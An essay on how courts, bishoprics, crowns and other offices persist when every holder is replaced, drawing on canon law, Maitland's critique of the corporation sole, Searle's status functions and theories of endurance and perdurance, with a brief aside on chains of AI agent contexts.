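# How Offices and Organizations Persist When Every Holder Is Replaced

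## Offices, holders and organizations

An office, such as a judgeship, bishopric or presidency, is a position whose powers and duties pass from each holder to the next. An organization is a group with internal positions and rules, such as a court, a college or a firm. Offices and organizations often outlive everyone who has served in them. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether what survives is the people themselves, a structure with places for people to fill, a position that exists because certain rules create it, or a series of recorded decisions.

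Suppose a court has nine judges, who rule in its first year that a landowner may not block a footpath the public has long used. Every three years, one of these judges retires and a successor takes the seat. By the twenty-seventh year, none of the original nine is left. In the thirtieth year, another landowner fences off such a path, and the nine current judges apply the footpath ruling as their own court's law. They write "we held," although none of them took part in the first case. The ruling binds them in the sense that it stands until the court overturns it by its own procedure.

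Real courts behave this way. In June 2026, according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026), the United States Supreme Court overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous decision that had limited the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. The decision had remained in force for 91 years, long after the justices who made it had died. People regard the court that overturned it as the same court that made it.

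### Office, holder, organization, legal person

The holder of an office is the person or thing that occupies it at a given time. A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. In daily speech, "the court" or "the bishop" can mean an office, its holder or a legal person, which causes few problems until one of them changes and another does not.

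In the familiar case, an office stays the same while its holder changes. *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2022) gives the example of Amy Coney Barrett succeeding Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the Supreme Court. A person can also leave one office and keep another. Jerome Powell was both chairman and a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. When his term as chairman ended in May 2026, Kevin Warsh took over the chair, but Powell stayed on as a governor, AP reports.

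An organization can gain or lose offices and still persist. Lasagni notes that Italy cut its Parliament from 945 members to 600 after a referendum in 2020. Few people would say that losing 345 seats ended the Parliament. Offices can also come first, with the organization growing around them later. The statute that set up the United States Department of War in 1789 created little more than a Secretary and a chief clerk to keep the records.

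An organization's legal personality can also change or persist independently of its people, rules and activities. A school that moves into a newly registered company over the summer may open in September with the same teachers, pupils and rules, but under a different legal person. A registered company can sell its whole business, dismiss its staff and start again in another trade while remaining the same legal person. The nine-seat court need not be a legal person, since the state can own the building and pay the judges. English law treats some offices as legal persons in their own right, under a doctrine called the corporation sole.

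### Whether a holder owns the office

In *Toward a Theory of Office*, the political scientist Carpenter (2025) argues that his discipline has neglected how an office can be separated from the person who holds it, although government depends on this. He observes that laws generally assign power using common nouns rather than proper nouns. The American drug statute of 1938 gives authority over new drugs to "the Secretary", and later regulations delegate parts of that authority to the holders of 33 positions in the Food and Drug Administration. Officials gain these powers when appointed and lose them when they leave, whoever they are.

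Carpenter traces the idea behind this to the French jurist Jean Bodin, who in the sixteenth century called an office "a thing borrowed". Bodin had in mind a kind of loan in Roman law under which the borrower may use a thing but must return it. In his view, the lender is the sovereign or the commonwealth as a whole. George Washington used similar language when he gave up command of the Continental Army in 1783, writing that he had "surrendered up my Public trust to those who committed it to me".

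On this conception, nobody can take an office by force either. In 1092 the French king imprisoned Ivo, bishop of Chartres, and Ivo's allies planned an armed rescue. Ivo wrote to rebuke them, arguing that a man who had not gained his bishopric by arms could not recover it by arms, since that would make him an invader and no longer a pastor.

Carpenter acknowledges that practice often went against the doctrine that an office is not its holder's property. Churchmen bought bishoprics. French and English officials bought posts as investments, and in England a buyer could also purchase the right to take over a post once its holder was gone. Parliament ended the direct sale of offices through a series of acts between 1809 and 1832. The doctrine largely prevailed, but only after centuries in which many people acted against it.

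The history of selling offices counts against the claim that a holder may not sell an office or leave it to an heir, but not against the claim that the office is distinct from its holder. Selling an office presupposes that distinction, because a man cannot sell a thing that is no more than himself. The legal scholar Katz (2020), in *Ownership and Offices*, goes further than most lawyers would and treats owning land as itself a kind of office, a position of authority over how others may deal with the land. Her owner chooses a successor by selling or bequeathing the land, whereas Ivo forbade bishops to choose their successors and required that others choose them. Yet Katz insists as firmly as Carpenter that an office is impersonal and separable from its holder, and she adds that it can therefore be vacant.

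Katz also writes that an office is a person's warrant for making decisions on behalf of others, and she warns against picturing it as a hidden entity that acts through its holder. On her account, a holder who goes beyond the warrant is personally liable. A bailiff with a court order may seize a debtor's goods, but if he seizes a neighbour's goods by mistake he is liable like anyone else, because the office gave him no authority over them. The warning is useful, but it is hard to reconcile with her point about vacancy. While a seat is empty nobody has the warrant, yet something must still exist for the next person to be appointed to.

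The question of property came before the Supreme Court on the same day it discarded *Humphrey's Executor*. President Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine justices let her stay in post while her lawsuit continues, on the ground that the statute entitled her to notice and a chance to respond. They did not decide whether the firing also breached the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which protects "life, liberty, or property". The lower courts had thought it probably did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas, in a dissent quoted by News From The States, objected that "government officials do not own the public offices in which they serve". If an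 office is like a loan, as Bodin thought, both sides may be partly right, because someone who borrows a thing for a fixed term may be entitled to keep it until the term ends, and to object if the lender takes it back early, without owning it.

### Numerical and qualitative identity

Asking whether a court is "the same" in its thirtieth year as in its first can mean asking about either numerical or qualitative identity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Persistence in Time* defines numerical identity as the relation that each thing bears to itself and to nothing else. Superman is numerically identical to Clark Kent because they are one person. Qualitative identity is perfect similarity, which two separate water molecules might have.

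The nine-seat court has plainly changed in its qualities, since its judges are different people, perhaps with different politics. The question is whether it is numerically the same court or a second court that has replaced the first. The Supreme Court recounts a contrasting example in *Trump v. Cook*. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and let the charter lapse in 1811. In 1816 it chartered the Second Bank, which was a numerically distinct bank despite having similar functions and similar independence from the government.

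Lasagni points out that counting groups correctly matters because people treat organized groups as agents that can do wrong, and whether a group today is responsible for what a group did decades ago depends on whether it is the same group. The footpath ruling raises a milder form of this issue, since later judges can truthfully say "we held" only if their court is the one that made the ruling. The ruling's survival does not prove that it is the same court, however. A legislature could close the old court, open a new one, and order the new judges to follow every ruling of the old one. The footpath would then stay open even though there had been two courts.

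### Enduring, perduring and stages

Philosophers use "persist" as a neutral word for lasting. In a definition David Lewis introduced in 1986, a thing persists if and only if it exists at various times. They disagree about how things persist, and there are three main theories.

On the first view, a thing endures, meaning that it is wholly present whenever it exists. The entire court was present in its first year and is present now, although some of its members have been replaced. In the same way, a person is still wholly present after losing a tooth.

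On the second view, a thing perdures, meaning that it persists by having different temporal parts at different times. Football matches clearly last in this way, since the first half is one part of the match and the second half is another. Perdurantists think that tables and people do too, and that they extend through time as they extend through space. The court would then extend over thirty years, and this year's court would be one part of it.

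The third is stage theory, which Katherine Hawley defends in *How Things Persist*. On this theory, the name of an ordinary thing refers to a momentary stage, a different one each time somebody uses the name. "The court" means the court-stage that exists now. "The court ruled on footpaths thirty years ago" is true because an earlier stage made the ruling and is a counterpart of the present one, meaning that suitable causal relations link the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the theory to deny that ordinary objects persist at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* (2004) emphasizes how the theory makes sense of everyday talk about the past and the future.

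The theories differ on how one thing can have incompatible properties, as when a banana is unripe on Monday and overripe on Friday. Perdurantists say that one temporal part of the banana is unripe and another is overripe. Stage theorists say that different momentary bananas have the two properties. Many endurantists reply that the banana stands in one relation to Monday and another to Friday, and critics object that this leaves the banana with no nature of its own. Endurantists can more easily explain how a court has Judge Adams as a member in its first year but not in its thirtieth, because membership is already a relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a mixed view, on which self-sufficient things such as organisms have no temporal parts, but things that depend on others for their existence, such as universities, do. Someone who holds this view could say that courts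 perdure even though their judges endure.

None of this settles whether the nine-seat court survived. Lasagni notes in a footnote that the question of what lasting consists in is separate from the question of which changes a group can last through. An endurantist still has to say when a change of judges would end the court, a perdurantist which court-parts belong to one court, and a stage theorist which earlier stages count as counterparts. Lasagni writes with endurance in the background, partly because it lets a changed group be strictly the same one, but she says her question can be put in terms of any of the three theories.

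### Gradual and simultaneous turnover

Complete turnover is the replacement, at once or over time, of every holder or member. In the footpath story it is gradual. Each new judge joins eight who were already there, so each bench shares eight of its nine members with the one before. Identity is transitive (if A is B, and B is C, then A is C), but overlap is not, since the first bench and the last have nobody in common. Anyone who explains the court's persistence by overlap therefore has to appeal to the chain of benches, and say that the court lasts as long as each bench shares enough members with the one before.

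Some institutions have such a chain by design. The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors on staggered fourteen-year terms. If every governor served exactly one full term, one would leave every two years, and the board would turn over completely in fourteen years without having more than one newcomer at a time.

In a different version of the story, all nine judges retire on a Friday evening and nine new ones take the oath on Monday morning. This breaks the chain of overlapping judges and leaves the court with no judges for a weekend. If the court needs overlap to persist, the old court ended on Friday, and Monday's judges cannot write "we held" about the footpath. But the speed of the change makes no difference if the court persists because the right people filled the seats in the right way.

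An office with only one holder, such as a bishopric, cannot change hands gradually, so every succession is a complete and sudden turnover. An account of persistence that can handle only gradual replacement will have trouble with most offices.

Nine retired judges who met and decided a case would have no claim to be the court, however long they had served on it, unless perhaps their retirement had been unlawful. This is a first reason to doubt that a court is just its judges. The case differs from the old puzzle about a ship whose owner replaces its planks one by one while somebody else builds a second ship from the old planks. In the puzzle, both ships have some claim to be the original.

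### Chains of AI agents

The same questions now arise for AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a language model, pursues a task by taking actions, such as searching files or running code, and reading the results. The model works from a context, a limited stretch of text, and when that context ends it keeps only what it or the surrounding software has recorded elsewhere. A task too long for one context can pass along an agent chain, a series of contexts that each start from records left by earlier ones. Each handover replaces everything that was doing the work, as the arrival of a new bishop does, yet people may still speak of one agent that has been working for a week. Such a chain could be a social object like a court or a bishopric, with contexts as its successive holders, or it could be only a series of separate workers, each reading the last one's notes.

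## The legal doctrine that an office never dies

Medieval popes could not personally hear every dispute that reached Rome, so they delegated many to local churchmen. A pope might write to the abbot of a monastery near the quarrel and tell him to hear both sides and decide. If the abbot died before the case ended, the parties needed to know whether the next abbot could finish it or they had to ask Rome for a new commission.

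Pope Alexander III, who reigned from 1159 to 1181, ruled that when a pope gave power to "the abbot" of a certain house without giving his personal name, it passed to the next abbot, but power given to a man by name ended when he died. The ruling appears in a decretal (a papal letter on a question of law) called *Quoniam abbas* after its opening words. American drug law similarly gives its powers to "the Secretary" rather than to a named person.

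Gregory IX included *Quoniam abbas* in his official collection of decretals, the *Decretalium compilatio*, which was the basis of Catholic law from 1234 to 1918, according to canonlaw.info. Another chapter on delegated judges in the same collection deals with several judges whom the pope has appointed together. When one of them dies, the others lose their authority too, unless the commission provides otherwise. Church lawyers therefore did not assume that delegated power would outlive its holders unless whoever granted it had arranged for that.

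Teachers of canon law wrote explanatory notes, or glosses, on the collection. Liu (2022), in *Investigating the Margins*, studies the standard set, which Bernard of Parma compiled in the thirteenth century. To explain how a new abbot could act on a letter sent to a dead one, the glossators relied on the maxim that the dignity does not die (*dignitas non moritur*). By "dignity" they meant a high office considered apart from the man in it. *Dignitas nunquam perit* (Walters, 2001), a study of the decretal's consequences in church and secular law, takes its title from another version of the maxim, "the dignity never perishes." Glossators also wrote that a predecessor and his successor count as one person.

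The maxim goes further than the ruling required. Alexander's decision makes sense if "the abbot" means whoever is abbot when there is something to do, just as a notice telling passengers to ask the driver applies to every driver on the route. On that reading, nobody holds the pope's commission between one abbot's death and the next one's election, and it takes effect again when the new abbot is elected. The glossators' explanation adds a dignity, distinct from both abbots, that keeps the commission in the meantime. Under either explanation, the new abbot can finish the case.

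### From abbots to kings

Kantorowicz's *The King's Two Bodies* (1957) is the best-known history of how lawyers came to think of monarchs in this way. It traces the idea of a king who never dies to an unbroken dynasty, a Crown that lawyers treated as a corporate body, and an immortal royal dignity. The last is the canonists' maxim about abbots and bishops, applied to kings. Some jurists compared such a dignity to the phoenix, because only one phoenix lives at a time and it is the whole species. The comparison suits any office with a single holder, such as a bishopric.

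Kantorowicz wrote no separate chapter on the two-bodies idea in church offices. Baldisson (2024) notes in *The Pope's Two Bodies* that Kantorowicz excused the omission in his preface by claiming he had covered the church's side indirectly. Kantorowicz's book therefore explains more fully how royal lawyers used the maxim that an office never dies than what it meant for an abbot.

English law had long treated the king as a mortal man. The legal historian Maitland (1901), in *The Crown as Corporation*, searched the yearbooks, the medieval reports of argument in the royal courts, and found very little about the king that was not literally true of a man, "of an Edward or a Henry". The language changed soon after 1550, in cases reported by the lawyer Edmund Plowden. One of them, in 1561, concerned land in the duchy of Lancaster that Edward VI had granted away before he was twenty-one. An ordinary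 landowner could later have undone a grant made at that age. The crown lawyers argued that a king has two bodies, a natural one that can be a child and a politic one that contains the office and government and is never under age. Plowden's report describes the two as "together indivisible" while the king lives.

The Lancaster case was about a king's youth, but the same reasoning covers his death. The body politic can neither be a child nor die, and when the king's natural body dies, the body politic passes to his successor. Plowden's lawyers called this a demise, meaning a transfer. Maitland thought the reasoning was "metaphysiological" nonsense. Half a century later, Kantorowicz treated it as a doctrine with deep roots in theology and canon law. Both may be right, since a doctrine's long history doesn't make its reasoning sound.

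### Who owned the parson's land

English lawyers developed their own version of the undying office for the parson, the priest in charge of a parish. He lived partly off the glebe, a plot of land that each parson used while he served and the next one then took over. The lawyers had difficulty saying who held the fee simple, which is full ownership with no time limit.

The church and its glebe had once belonged to the patron, the local lord whose family had built the church. *The Corporation Sole* (Maitland, 1900) describes how church law reduced his ownership in the twelfth century to little more than the right to choose the next parson. Pope Alexander III, who issued *Quoniam abbas*, supplied the theory by treating this right as the Church's thanks to a generous founder rather than as part of owning the building. English law did not follow him on every point, but the patron had lost the glebe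 and nobody else had clearly gained it.

It was doubtful that the parson owned the land. If he sold some of it without the consent of the patron and the bishop, his successor could take it back. The parson also could not use the writ of right, the legal action open to full owners. It was even more doubtful that the parish church owned the land. In 1421 a senior barrister named Rolfe argued that a gift of land to God and the church of St Peter at Westminster was valid because "the church" there meant the abbot and his monks. A parish church, he said, was only "a house made of stones and walls and roof", and a house could not receive a gift.

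In 1430 the judges disagreed about what rights a parson had in the glebe. Cottesmore thought that the parson held it only for his lifetime and that the patron owned what remained. Paston thought that the parson had the fee simple, because donors gave the land to him and his successors and kept nothing back. Chief Justice Babington said that an abbot's freehold stays in the house when he dies, and the house cannot be empty, whereas a parson's death leaves the church empty. The right must therefore go to the patron, he argued, even though the patron can take no profit from the land. Ninety years later the court was still divided in much the same way.

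Thomas Littleton was a judge whose fifteenth-century *Tenures* became the standard textbook on land. He wrote that the fee simple, or full ownership, of a parson's glebe (the land attached to his church) is in abeyance, existing only "in the remembrance, intendment, and consideration of law". Others, he added, say that such a right is *in nubibus*, in the clouds. He then had to explain how a parson, with the consent of the patron and the bishop, could commit the glebe to a payment that bound every later parson. He answered that a new parson owes his post to the patron and the bishop, and so should accept what they have lawfully done. Maitland points out that Littleton would not have needed this argument if he had thought of the office itself as the owner, because the same owner would have promised the payment and would still owe it.

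### How the parson became a corporation

Most of these lawyers thought of a corporation as a body of people, such as the burgesses of a town or an abbot with his monks, that remained the same while its members changed. In 1522 Chief Justice Fineux said that a corporation needs both a head and a body, and that even the king could not make one out of a single man, J.S., who "is not a permanent thing and cannot have successors".

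Richard Broke took a different view in his *Grand Abridgement*, a digest of older cases published in 1568, ten years after his death. One can give land to a parson and his successors, he noted, "and so this is a corporation by the common law". In the margin beside another entry he wrote "Corporacion en le person", a corporation in the parson. Edward Coke, the most influential English legal writer of the early seventeenth century, then divided all corporations into "sole" and "aggregate of many". He classed parsons, bishops, the king and the chamberlain of the City of London as corporations sole.

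Coke made this division while commenting on a passage of Littleton that seems to call a parson a body politic. The crucial words are missing from the earliest editions, and Maitland concluded that it would be very rash to credit Littleton with them. So one of the main divisions in the English law of persons began partly as a comment on words that someone else had inserted.

The clearest defence of the new category is in William Blackstone's *Commentaries*, published from 1765. If the first parson of a village had owned the glebe as a private man, he argued, it might have gone to his heir when he died, and his creditors could have pursued it for his debts. At best, the heir would have had to convey the land to the next parson, with the same trouble and expense at every later death. The law avoids this by making the parson and his successors a corporation, so that the parson, as parson, never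 dies. For Blackstone, today's parson and a predecessor from seven centuries ago are in law "one and the same person". Canon lawyers had already said the same of abbots, but Blackstone credited the English with corporations of one, remarking that "the Roman lawyers had no notion" of them.

### Maitland's objections

Before attacking the idea, Maitland traced its origins by checking the cases that Broke had cited. In one, from the reign of Henry VI, a plaintiff claims an annuity from a parson on the ground that the parson and all his predecessors have paid it. In another, from the reign of Edward IV, Justice Danby says that a donor who gives land to a parson and his successors cannot take it back when the parson dies. Both cases support Broke's statement of the law, but nobody in either case calls the parson a corporation. Maitland looked for the word in many other places where it might have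 appeared and did not find it, though he was careful not to claim that it never occurs.

He did find that lawyers occasionally applied it to chantry priests, whom founders endowed to sing masses. In 1448 somebody sued as "John Chaplain of the Chantry of B. Mary of Dale", and when the other side complained that he had left out his surname, the reply was that this was his corporate name. Chantries were a small class, however, and the licences that founders obtained for them had more to do with the rules against giving land to the Church than with creating artificial persons.

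Parsons had been succeeding one another on the glebe for centuries before anyone thought of them as corporations. Blackstone presented treating the parson as a corporation as the solution to a problem of inheritance, but medieval courts were already keeping the glebe from the parson's heirs without it. This history alone does not refute Blackstone, since a doctrine can be recent and still be sound.

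The objection Maitland pressed hardest was that the corporation sole did not own the land between parsons, the one time it was needed. Coke agreed with Littleton that the freehold falls into abeyance when a parson dies, and he extended the rule to bishops, deans and "every other sole corporation". Even during a parson's life, Coke allowed him full ownership only for some purposes and a lifetime interest for others. Blackstone's claim that the parson never dies therefore did not fit the land law he was explaining.

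Without help from custom or statute, a corporation sole also could not own movable goods, and it probably could not make contracts except in connection with land. Acts of Parliament were inconsistent about whether the corporation was distinct from the man who held the office. One nineteenth-century statute dissolved every ecclesiastical corporation in Ireland, sole or aggregate, and so plainly treated the corporation as separate from the clergyman. But a statute on time limits for lawsuits lists archbishops, bishops and parsons as examples of corporations sole, as though the corporation were the man.

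For Maitland, the mark of a separate legal person was that it could deal with the people who made it up. His example was eight men who sold a colliery to a company of which they were the only members. In 1894 the Court of Appeal treated this as a sale by eight persons to a ninth, although the whole price was paid in the company's own shares. A bishop, however, could not grant a lease to himself, because the courts held that he could not be both landlord and tenant. Maitland found no case in which a man had sued the corporation sole that he supposedly was, or in which it had sued him. An executor keeps a dead person's goods apart from his own, and nobody thinks that this requires a second person called the executorship. Maitland saw no reason to treat a clergyman differently, and concluded that the ecclesiastical corporation sole is "either natural man or juristic abortion".

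Later company law supports his test but weakens the older claim that one man cannot be enough. In 1960 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, heard the case of a pilot named Lee, who had died in a crash while flying for a crop-dusting company. He controlled the company and owned nearly all its shares. The judges held that he had been its employee, so his widow could claim compensation. Lee had in effect hired himself, which a bishop could not have done, though both cases involve only one man. Company law has rules that treat the company's acts and the man's as separate, and the law of bishops and parsons had hardly any.

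### The death of a king

Maitland wrote that the idea would hardly have been worth an epitaph if Coke had confined it to the Church. But Coke put the king in the same class as the parson, and Maitland, borrowing a joke from Gilbert and Sullivan, said that English lawyers had "parsonified" the king.

The theory achieved little, as the effects of a monarch's death show. In early times the king's peace died with him, and men could rob one another until a new king enforced a new peace. Later kings delegated powers to judges and officials, but these delegations ended when the king died, so every lawsuit stopped and the parties had to begin again. Here the person who granted the power had died, whereas in *Quoniam abbas* it was the person who received it.

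Even after lawyers had decided that the king's politic body was immortal, a king's death still had legal consequences, which Parliament had to remove one by one, starting in the first year of Edward VI's reign. When Victoria came to the throne in 1837, Parliament still had to pass a statute about military commissions, which had needed the successor's signature after each monarch's death. The theory also failed to separate the money in the Exchequer from the king's own money. George III still needed Parliament's permission to own land as a private man.

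After the rebellion of 1715, the Crown took over the estates of Lord Derwentwater, whose tenants in the barony of Langley paid a fee whenever their lord died. Their new lord was the king in his politic capacity, "which in consideration of law never dies", so the tenants might have argued that they would never owe the fee again. In 1738 Parliament passed an Act requiring them to pay whenever a king or queen died, as though the monarch had been a private person.

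Maitland thought the lawyers had treated the wrong thing as a legal person. In his view, the king is the head of a "corporation aggregate of many", a very large organized community that may be called the Crown or, better, the Commonwealth. The king does not owe the national debt, he argued, and neither do the ministers of the day, who will be gone before the creditors are paid. Eighteenth-century statutes therefore had to introduce a debtor called "the Publick". He thought the American states had already reached the sensible position, since each had its own name, its own property and the power to sue.

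Parliament had meanwhile been making ministers into corporations sole, including the Postmaster-General in 1840 and the Solicitor to the Treasury in 1876. "When a Postmaster-General dies, what becomes of the freehold of countless post offices?" Maitland asked. By analogy with the parson, it would have no owner until a successor took office. He granted that the throne, unlike these posts, is never vacant. But that is because the throne is hereditary and the heir takes over at the moment of death, so the rule of succession prevents a gap without any need for an immortal body.

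### What the device still does

Maitland expected corporations aggregate to replace corporations sole eventually. This happened with the glebe, which passed in 1978 to diocesan boards of finance, which are companies. But Church of England bishops and many parish clergy are still corporations sole, and governments find the form convenient for ministers. An order setting up a new British department usually makes its secretary of state, together with all successors, a corporation sole, so the department's buildings and contracts stay with the office when the prime minister reshuffles the cabinet.

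In 1901, the year of Maitland's paper, Parliament also made a general rule for the death of the monarch. Under the Demise of the Crown Act, people who hold office under the Crown keep their posts without a new appointment. Judges and ministers therefore stayed in office when Elizabeth II died in September 2022. The nature of the Crown itself remains as unsettled as it was in 1901. In *M v Home Office* (1993), Lord Woolf said that the Crown could properly be described as either a corporation sole or a corporation aggregate. He did not need to choose between them to decide the case, which was about whether a court could hold a minister in contempt.

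Parliament addressed vacancies in section 180 of the Law of Property Act 1925. If somebody transfers property to a corporation sole while the office is vacant, the property vests in the next holder on appointment, who may refuse it. A contract made with the office during a vacancy takes effect, once there is a new holder, as if the vacancy had been filled beforehand. Property that a corporation sole already owns passes to each successor in turn and is treated as having always done so, and this part of the section expressly includes the Crown. These rules cover most of the practical problems that Maitland had identified.

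California's legislators went further. Under the state's Corporations Code, the presiding officer of a church can form a corporation sole to manage its property, and section 10008 gives that corporation perpetual existence and continuity of existence "notwithstanding vacancies in the incumbency thereof". While the post is empty, the corporation can still receive gifts and bequests as if somebody held it. This makes it more like a company run by one person than like Coke's corporation sole, which was a mortal man.

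A trading company also depends on statute for its existence and powers, and Maitland himself used a company to show what a true corporation looks like. A follower of his therefore can't dismiss the artificial person as superfluous in both places just because a statute produces the result. The better point in Maitland's favour is that the English section works without anything that lasts through the vacancy. The law waits for a new holder and then backdates, treating matters as far as it can as if there had been no interval.

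Suppose a landowner deeds a house to the bishop of a diocese while the office is vacant. In California, the corporation sole owns the house from that day. In England, the new bishop will own it on appointment, so nobody needs to say who owned it in the meantime. The diocese gets the house either way, but only the Californian description requires that something existed during the vacancy to own it. Littleton's doctrine that the fee simple was in the clouds, with no owner at all, also served parishes for centuries. The fact that these rules work therefore doesn't show which description of the office is true.

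An unbroken line of ownership does not show that there is one lasting owner. In 1858 Parliament arranged for the clerk of the peace in each county to hold property as a corporation sole. In 1888 it created county councils and transferred that property to them. The land passed by law from one legal person to another with no gap in ownership, yet nobody thinks the clerk of the peace and the county council were the same thing.

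## The view that there are only people, with statuses and memberships

Some philosophers hold that every office or organization, such as a presidency or a court, is nothing more than people and physical things, with people accepting one another as having certain rights and duties. English law, for example, can pass a bishop's house to his successor without saying who owned it in between, so perhaps we need not suppose that an office lasted through the vacancy. There was one bishop, then none, then another, and people treated the second as they had treated the first.

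The nine-seat court shows why this view is attractive. Whatever the court does, some person does. A judge writes the footpath ruling, a clerk files it, and a bailiff makes the landowner take down his fence. A full account of what these people did, and of why others obeyed them, seems to explain why the footpath stays open without mentioning a court that exists in addition to the people involved.

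The view also avoids a problem about how courts begin. A legislature can set up a court by passing a statute and abolish it by passing another. If the court is an object in its own right, the legislators create and destroy an object just by voting. Hansson Wahlberg (2014) argues in *Institutional Objects, Reductionism and Theories of Persistence* that people can hardly think a particular thing into existence, because their thoughts would then seem to act at a distance, which the special theory of relativity rules out. A wedding in Sydney that instantly makes a woman in London somebody's mother-in-law is not a counterexample, because the woman already existed and only acquires a new description. If there are only people, courts begin in the same way, when existing people acquire new descriptions.

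### Searle's theory of status functions

The American philosopher John Searle gave the most influential version of this view in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He distinguished rules that regulate something people could do without them, such as "Drive on the right", from rules that make an activity possible, such as the rules of chess. Without the rules of chess, people could push pieces around a board, but they couldn't play chess. Searle called rules of this second kind constitutive and gave their typical form as "X counts as Y in context C".

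For instance, pieces of paper that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issues under the authority of the Treasury (X) count as dollar bills (Y) in the United States (C). Being a dollar bill is a status function, a function that a thing has only because people accept it as having a certain status. A screwdriver can turn screws because of its shape, but the ink and paper of a bill don't give it the power to buy bread. Status functions usually carry rights, duties and entitlements, which Searle called deontic powers. The owner of a dollar bill has the right to pay with it, and a president has the right to veto laws and the duty to see that officials carry them out.

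Constitutive rules can build on one another. A certain human being counts as a citizen, and a certain citizen counts as the president. In his early work Searle insisted that every such chain must start from something that does not depend on a status, such as a human body or a piece of paper.

People also have to keep accepting a status for it to last. Hansson Wahlberg points out that an archaeologist who digs up an urn can truthfully call it an urn, although nobody has used it for centuries, because somebody once made it to be one. But someone whom a country no longer regards as its prime minister is only a former prime minister. People don't need to have each case in mind, however. They need only accept a general rule, such as that the winner of the election becomes president, even if some of them haven't heard who won.

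On this theory, counting X as Y does not produce a second object. The dollar bill is the piece of paper, and the president is the man or woman people regard as president. In a 2003 reply to a critic, which Hansson Wahlberg quotes, Searle pointed out that when he was alone in a room, it contained a taxpayer, a licensed driver, an American citizen and somebody who worked for California. He said that he was the only object of this kind in the room.

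Frank Hindriks, another philosopher of social objects, has suggested a different reading of Searle, on which the person constitutes the president as a lump of clay might constitute a statue. The person and the president would then be two things in one place. That is hard to reconcile with Searle's remark about the room. Hansson Wahlberg takes Searle to mean that the person and the president are identical, and adds that it would be absurd to deny that the 44th president was Barack Obama.

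On this view, no object lasts from one president to the next. The presidency is a status with certain powers and a rule about who acquires it, and one person after another has acquired and lost it. The glossators' explanation of *Quoniam abbas* can be read the same way. Their claim that an abbot and his successor count as one person has almost exactly Searle's form. The new abbot counts as the old one for the purpose of carrying out the pope's letter. Nobody has to believe that they are the same man, or that a dignity kept the commission between one abbot and the next.

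### The objection from Leibniz's Law

Whether the theory also works for a court depends on Leibniz's Law, the principle that if a and b are one and the same thing, then whatever is true of a is true of b. If the dollar bill is the piece of paper, and the paper has a torn corner, then so does the bill.

Presidents and barristers pass this test. When a woman of thirty qualifies as a barrister, the barrister is thirty, and nobody thinks a new being has appeared. If she later gives up the law, nobody has died. The barrister and the woman have the same history, so nothing prevents them from being the same thing.

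The theory is harder to apply to a government, in the sense of a cabinet of ministers, because Searle's formula needs a single X and a cabinet has many members. Hansson Wahlberg therefore looks for one object that the ministers together make up and that exists whatever anybody thinks. He rejects sets because most philosophers regard them as abstract and without location. He also rejects groups that can change their members, because they seem to last only while people regard them as groups, which would make being a group one more status in need of an X. He has a similar objection to Kit Fine's variable embodiments, objects that consist of different things at different times, since the principle that picks out their contents is partly conceptual. That leaves the sum of the ministers, a whole that consists of just those people, wherever they are.

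Hansson Wahlberg argues that if things endure, so that each is wholly present whenever it exists, then the sum of the ministers exists only while every one of them does.

1. A government, G, takes office. Its ministers make up a sum of people, A.
2. One minister dies and somebody else replaces her. The ministers now make up a different sum, B, but the government is still G.
3. If the government is whatever counts as the government, then G is identical with A (which counted as the government before the death) and also with B (which counts as the government now).
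4. Things that are identical with the same thing are identical with each other, so A is B. But A and B contain different people, so they are not identical.
5. Leibniz's Law leads to the same conclusion without any comparison of the two sums. G still exists after the minister's death, and A does not. G was the government before her death, and B was not.
6. Therefore G is neither A nor B.

The argument would work even if nobody had died. Sum A began to exist when the youngest minister was born, decades before G took office, and it would normally still exist after G lost an election. So even a government that never changed a minister would have a different history from the sum of its ministers. The same is true of the nine-seat court. Its first nine judges were all alive for many years before the court existed, and by its thirtieth year some of them may be dead while the court is still hearing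 cases.

Searle might have resisted the use of Leibniz's Law here, since he thought that true statements about institutions can become false when one name for a thing replaces another. A sheriff may count Jesse James as a criminal but not Mr Howard, although they are the same man. Hansson Wahlberg replies that such a case concerns what the sheriff thinks and doesn't show that one man both has and lacks some property. His own argument is about when G and A exist, which does not depend on what anyone calls them.

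He concludes that if things endure, Searle's theory covers much less than its critics had realized, and fails for cabinets, boards, committees, football teams, schools and hospitals. He doesn't claim to have refuted Searle about presidents, barristers or dollar bills. He also doesn't infer that a cabinet is a further object in its own right. Because he doubts that we can think things into existence, he suspects that any such object would be a shared fiction.

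### The rescue by other theories of persistence

The argument depends on endurance. If people and governments instead perdure, having different temporal parts at different times, then some object has the government's history. It consists only of the part of each minister's life spent in office, from appointment to departure, so it begins and ends exactly when the government does. In the same way, the nine-seat court would consist of Judge Adams from her oath to her retirement, her successor from his oath to his retirement, and so on for every seat. Complete turnover causes no difficulty. An empty weekend doesn't either, because perdurantists usually hold that any things have a sum, however scattered they are in space or time.

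The drawback is that no judge is part of the court. Adams the person includes her childhood and retirement, and the court contains only a segment of her. A perdurantist can say that she is part of it in a derivative sense, because one of her segments is. But people who think of their court as nine persons would still be wrong about what it contains.

Perdurantists also have to explain why the court, it seems, could have lasted a year longer when the sum of exactly those segments could not. They usually answer that "could have lasted longer" means one thing when said of a court and another when said of a sum. Hansson Wahlberg is sceptical of this answer and leaves the question for another occasion.

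Stage theory lets the court consist of whole judges. At any moment "the court" refers to the people then on the bench (strictly, to their momentary stages), so today's court is today's nine judges, much as Searle's formula requires. The court has lasted thirty years because earlier benches are its court-counterparts. A sum of nine people lasts only if it has counterparts made up of those same nine people, so the sum has not lasted as a bench for thirty years. Both statements are true of the same object because "lasted" means something different in each. The drawbacks are that "lasting" needs a separate sense for every kind of thing and that the reference of names shifts from moment to moment. Strictly speaking, there have also been endlessly many courts where there seemed to be one, although stage theorists have ways of explaining why nobody counts them like that.

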